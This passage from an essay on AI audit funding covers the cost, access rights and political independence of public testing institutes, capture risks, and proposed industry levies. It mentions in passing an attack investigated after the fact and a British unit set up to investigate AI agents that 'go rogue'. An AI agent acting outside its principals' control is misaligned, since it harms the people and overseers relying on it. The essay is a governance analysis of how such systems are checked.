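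Stein and colleagues call their estimate rough and simplistic. It rests on only nine cases, and some of the measures are crude, such as counting news results to see how much the public cares about an industry. The study also describes how industries arrange their audits without measuring whether the audits work. Still, the estimate fits with others. At an assumed $300,000 each, 300 employees would cost $90 million a year, close to what Britain already spends and to the nearly $100 million that Rep. Jay Obernolte thinks the American institute will need.

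Access is a weaker point for both institutes. Neither has a legal right to see a model, so a developer could turn UK AISI away just as it could METR, though refusing a government would probably be more embarrassing. The European Commission can demand access because Article 92 gives it that power, which a bigger budget alone wouldn't give anyone else. A law could give private auditors the same right, so access isn't really an argument for government staff.

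Governments have secret information that private assessors can't buy. The best people to test a model that helps with nuclear or biological weapons are those who know which details are dangerous, and some of those details are classified. Public employees can get security clearances more easily than most outsiders. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies handle tests that need deep access to a model or touch on national security, and that private firms audit governance and most company security under public supervision.

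The division seems sensible, and it reduces what taxpayers have to fund. If a levy funded the main audits, a government could concentrate on classified tests and on checking the auditors. Repeating a tenth of the 42 audits at $1 million each would cost about $4 million a year, or over 40% of CAISSI's present budget.

### Political pressure on publicly funded testers

The American institute's recent history is strong evidence against the fourth premise. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because of hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted part of a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments. The next director resigned after a few months. Two former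 officials told the Associated Press that staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office.

METR had to accept OpenAI's terms in the Hugging Face investigation, but it still published a long and damaging report. A publicly funded body couldn't publish at all, despite having a large country behind it. In these cases, dependence on a government restricted publication more than dependence on a developer's goodwill.

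The institute also had little influence inside government. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration restricted it, but that the results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Some people hope the new link to the White House will bring the institute more attention and money. It might, but an assessor that gains influence by moving closer to the president could find it harder to publish results he dislikes.

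Britain offers a better precedent. UK AISI published its unfavourable results on Astra within a month of release, and there is no public sign that ministers have suppressed a finding. The pressures on AISI are harder to see. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the October security package partly as a way to give investors confidence to build in Britain, and a government that wants OpenAI and Anthropic to invest may not welcome a report that embarrasses them.

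The companies are also becoming suppliers to the state. In the same package, the government put £165 million into a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which will also get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The initiative is separate from UK AISI's budget, so this doesn't compromise the institute directly. But it would be awkward if one part of the government depended on free models from companies that another part was supposed to test.

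Some of the political risk comes from how the institutes were set up. The Biden administration created the American one in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and again this year. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes Obernolte as saying it would be unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency. His bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the institute in law and give it $20 million a year. He offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it. FedScoop reports that he thought the exact need was still unknown, while Transformer's sources blame a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

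A legal basis would make it harder for a president to abolish the institute, but wouldn't necessarily stop him from silencing it. To prevent that, the law would have to require the institute to publish its findings by a fixed date, with redactions only for security or trade secrets, and protect its director from dismissal without cause. Funding for several years at a time would help too. Courts may not uphold every such protection, but a president would at least have to break a rule in public to silence the institute.

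A government can also reduce the risk of suppressed results by giving access to auditors with different funders. If an American institute, a European one and several privately funded assessors all have access, no single government can keep every bad result quiet. This is probably the best reason to keep donors involved even if public money becomes plentiful.

### Capture, slow hiring and the taxpayer's bill

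Opponents also worry about capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it supervises. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) criticised a plan for a working group of officials and industry executives to design federal reviews of new models, because the companies under review would help write the rules. Hatheway points out that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

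Capture is a real danger for every kind of auditor. Private assessors draw on the same small group of people and often on the same free computing. A well-funded public body can at least buy its own computing and pay experienced staff enough to stay. Hiring can still be difficult, as the case of Burns shows. A director from a frontier laboratory has the right knowledge, but rivals and politicians may assume he still favours his old employer.

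Governments are also slow to hire, and their pay rarely matches the laboratories'. UK AISI has still recruited over 100 technical staff. Kratsios suggests bringing experts into government for limited "tours of duty", which would help with recruitment but would also increase movement between government and industry. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies keep a list of accredited outside experts, with contracts agreed in advance, for times when several models arrive at once. Paying existing private auditors is quicker than building a new agency.

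One objection is that taxpayers shouldn't pay for checks on some of the richest companies in the world. This is a good argument against funding routine audits from taxes, and the levy would avoid that. The argument is weaker against publicly funding classified tests or repeat checks on auditors, because those mainly serve the public. A government may also want to pay for the first few years of routine audits while it sets up a levy, since the sums are small. Britain's extra £120 million ($161 million at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) is nearly four times the $42 million bill.

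British taxpayers have reason to complain, because Britain spends about eight times as much on testing as the United States does, even though most of the leading models are American. Everyone who uses the models benefits from the testing, including people in countries that pay nothing. Each government can therefore wait for others to pay, just as hospitals can. A British tax can't fix that, but a levy in each large market could if the funds recognised one another's audits and shared the cost.

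Public funding may also depend on recent scares. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October announcement came days after governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. After a year or two without a scare, the next increase could be harder to get, even if the risks had grown. A levy that rises with developers' use of computing would depend less on recent events.

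### Whether payment had changed by the end of 2026

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company. They didn't recommend one, because there was so little evidence on how the alternatives work. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few sources of such evidence.

By early December there were more proposals but hardly any new funding arrangements. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic, which favours pooled or government money in the long term, is still paying Faculty directly. No group of developers seems to have created a fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie proposed, and no legislature seems to have passed a levy.

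The new rules mostly keep the old model, in which developers choose and pay their auditors. Illinois will use it from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would use it for its licensed verifiers. In the White House Accord, companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to check that AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, but it remains unclear who will pay them. Insurers have publicly supported auditing only in general, as the AI Underwriting Company did by donating to AVERI.

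The clearest progress has been in funding from donors and the British government. New donor commitments let METR keep refusing fees, and UK AISI can expand. The British budget also includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). With a unit like this, a government wouldn't have to rely on unpaid investigators using the developer's own models, as happened after the Hugging Face attack. It is less clear whether the unit could make an American company hand over its logs.

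This slow progress could eventually hold back the most thorough audits. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, an audit can't count as AAL-3 if the audited company pays for it, however much access the auditor gets. In January they judged that AAL-3 wasn't yet feasible and called for research and early pilots to change that. If the pilots succeed, the methods could be ready before anyone has arranged lasting funding for the audits.
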